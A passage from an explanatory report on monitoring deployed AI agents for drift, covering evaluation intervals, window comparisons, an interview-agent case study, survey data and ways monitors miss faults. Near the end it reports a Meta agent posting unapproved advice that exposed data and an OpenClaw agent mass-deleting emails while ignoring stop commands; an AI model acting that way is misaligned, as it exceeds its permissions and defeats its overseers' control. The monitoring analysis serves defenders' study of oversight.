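P is the variance at the last batch, about 0.003 based on the published forecasts. For D, Zhang and Esposito use the April deployment's effect of 0.20, the largest they observed. That gives (0.040 − 0.003)/0.0074, or five weeks, with a 95% interval from 1 to 21 weeks. After five weeks without an evaluation or a deployment, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as the April deployment's had happened. For critical failures, after three months without evaluation, it could not tell whether the rate was near the top or the bottom of its past range.

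Both formulas assume that the agent's behaviour changes a little every week. This agent's behaviour seems to have stayed nearly constant and then changed suddenly, so five weeks is a rough guide to how long the firm could trust its records, and the real risk on any given day may be higher or lower. The firm doesn't need a formula for known deployments, since it can schedule a batch after each one.

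In the paper's model, evaluation has no value if no repair depends on the result. At micro1, a batch of results arrived about every two weeks, while production changed three times in five months. This may mean engineers' time was scarcer than information, although a policy of bundling many changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern.

### What a few large steps mean for comparing windows

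Rolling windows detect large steps more easily than slow ramps, but a step is visible only for a limited time, and waiting for human marks takes up part of it. At micro1, about half of a batch's marks were ready a week after the interviews. The May step would therefore have become visible around 8 June. A second batch could have confirmed it in mid-June, when the gap between the 7-day and 30-day windows was already closing. A firm that first checked the gaps in July would have missed the step.

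The batches were also small for the purpose, averaging about 200 recordings. The index had a standard deviation of 0.89 across recordings. If it were normally distributed, the difference between two batch medians would have a standard error of about 0.11, so a step of 0.34 would barely exceed a limit of three standard errors. Measurements the firm can take automatically from every interview, such as the delay before each reply, would have far less noise.

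Comparing neighbouring batches fails to detect the spring rise in critical failures. The rate rose by about 0.6 percentage points a week, or 1.2 points from one batch to the next, which is about as much as chance alone moves the rate in a batch of 200. Comparison with a fixed reference from March would have shown the 3.5-point rise more clearly.

A test version of the agent shows how monitoring can fail whatever window is used. While engineers were working on reconnection, reviewers' average impression of that version fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10. Scores on the nine checklist aspects barely moved, and the stability index went from 0.02 to −0.11. The checklist didn't cover what bothered the reviewers, so a monitor that tracked only the checklist would probably not have raised an alert. The problem never reached production. Zhang and Esposito conclude that a technical form should keep one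 question about overall quality.

### Support tickets as a second measure

Reviewers might share a blind spot, so Zhang and Esposito looked for evidence that did not depend on them. From 5 May to 17 September, candidates filed about 46 support tickets a day about interviews, and users filed about 312 a day about technical issues. The number of interview tickets did not fall, but technical tickets grew and the number of interviews roughly doubled. The ratio of interview tickets to technical tickets therefore fell by about 10% a month, and the number of interview tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month.

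They then split the period at five different dates. After each date, the index was higher, critical failures were rarer and the ticket ratio was lower. The five agreements are weaker support than they seem, because each series moved in nearly one direction all summer, and any two such series would agree at any date. The number of complaints also depends on who the candidates are, and the mix of candidates was changing. The ticket system started on 4 May, too late to check the rise in critical failures that spring. The tickets do support the direction of the adjusted trend, which was not visible in the raw marks.

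The paper cannot show whether evaluation caused the improvement, because the firm evaluated the agent throughout and had no comparison group. A study of one agent at one firm also cannot show how common drift is. Problems matching sound and picture made up 73% of Zara's critical failures, and a text-based support agent has no such problems. Zhang and Esposito expect less unlogged movement at firms that keep all configuration under version control and use dated model snapshots, and more where a model's name can point to a new version at any time.

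### Hosted models over time

Repeated tests of hosted models, which customers reach through a vendor's service, are relevant to one of the three suspected causes of the May step. Zhang and Esposito cite three such studies as evidence that model behaviour changes over time. The oldest is *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2024). Zhang and Esposito also cite it as a reason to treat every version of a model judge as a separate reviewer. Thomas Wiese (2026) compared generative AI systems over time, using a model judge calibrated for bias and anchored to human ratings. Casey Ford, Madison Van Doren and Emily Dix (2026) evaluated harm in two phases across eight releases of multimodal models, which handle more than text.

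Such a study can use the same prompts on every date, which rules out changes in the task mix as an explanation, but it still provides little information about a particular agent. A comparison between releases shows what might happen when a company upgrades, but a provider can also update a model silently, without changing its name. A shift in a model's answers also doesn't determine how an agent built on it will use its tools, because the agent has its own prompt, memory and permissions.

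However, a company can use the same design. If micro1 had sent a fixed set of prompts to its vendor's models every day, a shift in the answers in late May would have suggested that the vendor was the cause, while unchanged answers would have made the other two explanations more likely.

### A baseline learned from a faulty system

Every comparison of windows assumes that the agent performed acceptably during the baseline period. When reviewers began scoring Zara's interviews, 63% lost a mark for conversation structure. If the baseline had been built only from those weeks, that rate would have counted as normal, and the later improvement to 23% would have triggered the alert.

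*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) shows how a constant fault can also hide other errors. The researchers ran a synthetic test, with no data from live service, on an early-stage system for checking audit documents. The system had two known defects: it read every document as an invoice, and the component meant to compare documents received none. The researchers prepared 120 sets of documents and planted one error, such as a wrong total or an impossible date, in each of 100 of them. They also ran a clean version of those 100 sets, for 220 runs in all.

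The monitors did not distinguish the clean runs from the ones with errors. One monitor, which checked whether extracted data matched the source, reported 45.7 problems per run with a standard deviation of only 1.0, because the invoice defect affected everything equally. Boston and colleagues expect such complete masking only when a fault is constant and doesn't depend on the content. A fault that appears only in long documents, for example, should leave errors in short ones detectable.

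They did not test rolling baselines, but their figures suggest how one would behave. With a baseline of about 45.7 problems and very little scatter, each new faulty run would score near zero and look healthy. Once somebody repaired the defect, the count should drop to nearly zero, about 45 standard deviations below the baseline. The repair would therefore trigger the monitor's first serious alert. Before freezing a reference, an operator needs an absolute check, such as having someone read a sample of sessions and judge whether the work is good enough to serve as the reference.

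The same test contains two warnings about monitors themselves:

- One efficiency monitor compared each document with the others in its run and used a limit of 3 standard deviations. A run had only about ten documents, too few for such a score, and the published totals contain no findings from this monitor.
- Of the 243 findings rated critical, 220 came from a monitor that fired once in every run. It was counting hidden files that the simulator had created, so its perfect consistency had nothing to do with the agent.

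### An incident too short for a daily median

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. According to The Tech Portal's *Rogue Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data to engineers* (2026), the agent posted its answer without the first engineer's permission, and the advice was wrong. When the engineer followed it, unauthorised staff could see large amounts of internal and user-related data for about two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. The News International's *AI gone wrong?* reports that a Meta spokesperson told The Verge that no user data was compromised, and that more human checking would have prevented the incident.

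If the agent handled 400 sessions a day at an even rate and behaved abnormally in every session during those two hours, about 33 sessions, or 8% of the day's total, would have been affected. If all their values were extreme, the daily median would have moved by about 1.8 standard errors, too little to trigger an alert at a limit of 3.

A monitor would have had less to observe than the two hours suggest, because they measure how long the data stayed exposed, and the reports describe only one flawed answer. The agent's trajectory may have looked ordinary except for one step, the unapproved post. A rule requiring approval before the agent posted anything could have stopped it, and a count of unapproved posts could at least have recorded it. A single bad answer is not drift, so a drift monitor that missed it would not have malfunctioned.

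The Tech Portal reports a similar case from the month before. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety and alignment at Meta, had connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email, and it began deleting messages in bulk. It kept going despite her commands to stop, until she ended its processes manually. Failures like these do their damage within one session, so permissions and limits on single actions matter more than any daily summary.

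### What companies say about their baselines

In a survey by the security company Abnormal AI, 46% of respondents said their organisations were "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for AI agents. The respondents were 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior*. Abnormal AI sells behavioural security tools, so it benefits when the problem looks large. The survey also collected opinions and didn't test the organisations' baselines.

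Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that about two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective at spotting unusual agent behaviour. About half had baselines for agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins. Yet 72% thought they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human accounts than from people. That confidence is hard to reconcile with the smaller share that had baselines for agents, although "non-human" also includes simple software such as a nightly backup, which is far more predictable than an agent.

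A rolling window needs a series of sessions from the same agent, but deployed agents can be short-lived and hard to identify. One security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team might see the network traffic from such an agent without knowing which agent produced it. A company that creates a new agent for every job has to group its agents by role or task before it can compare sessions.

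Just over half of the respondents said that investigating and repairing an anomaly usually takes at least four hours from detection. This figure covers all behavioural anomalies, including those of human users. If it also holds for agents, an exposure like Meta's would be over before many organisations had finished investigating it. A four-hour delay hardly matters for a change that has built up over weeks, and false alarms are the bigger problem there. Respondents named false alarms and the difficulty of defining normal activity as the most common obstacles to wider use of baselines.

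The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) heard similar complaints from a broader group at three workshops in 2025 with government, industry and academic experts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises the workshops and a review of 87 papers. It lists baselines and thresholds as a gap, defined as an area that lacks sufficient attention. It lists detecting drift and tracking performance over long periods as barriers, or known obstacles, and describes validated monitoring methods as still at an early stage.

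Workshop participants did not settle how often to monitor. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others wondered whether to monitor on a schedule or after particular events. One answer is Zhang and Esposito's rule, to evaluate after every known change and, between changes, at intervals based on the rate of unexplained movement. Rao and colleagues could not have considered this rule because their literature review ended in June 2025. Their report collects what practitioners said and wrote, but does not measure how often deployed systems drift or how quickly anyone notices.
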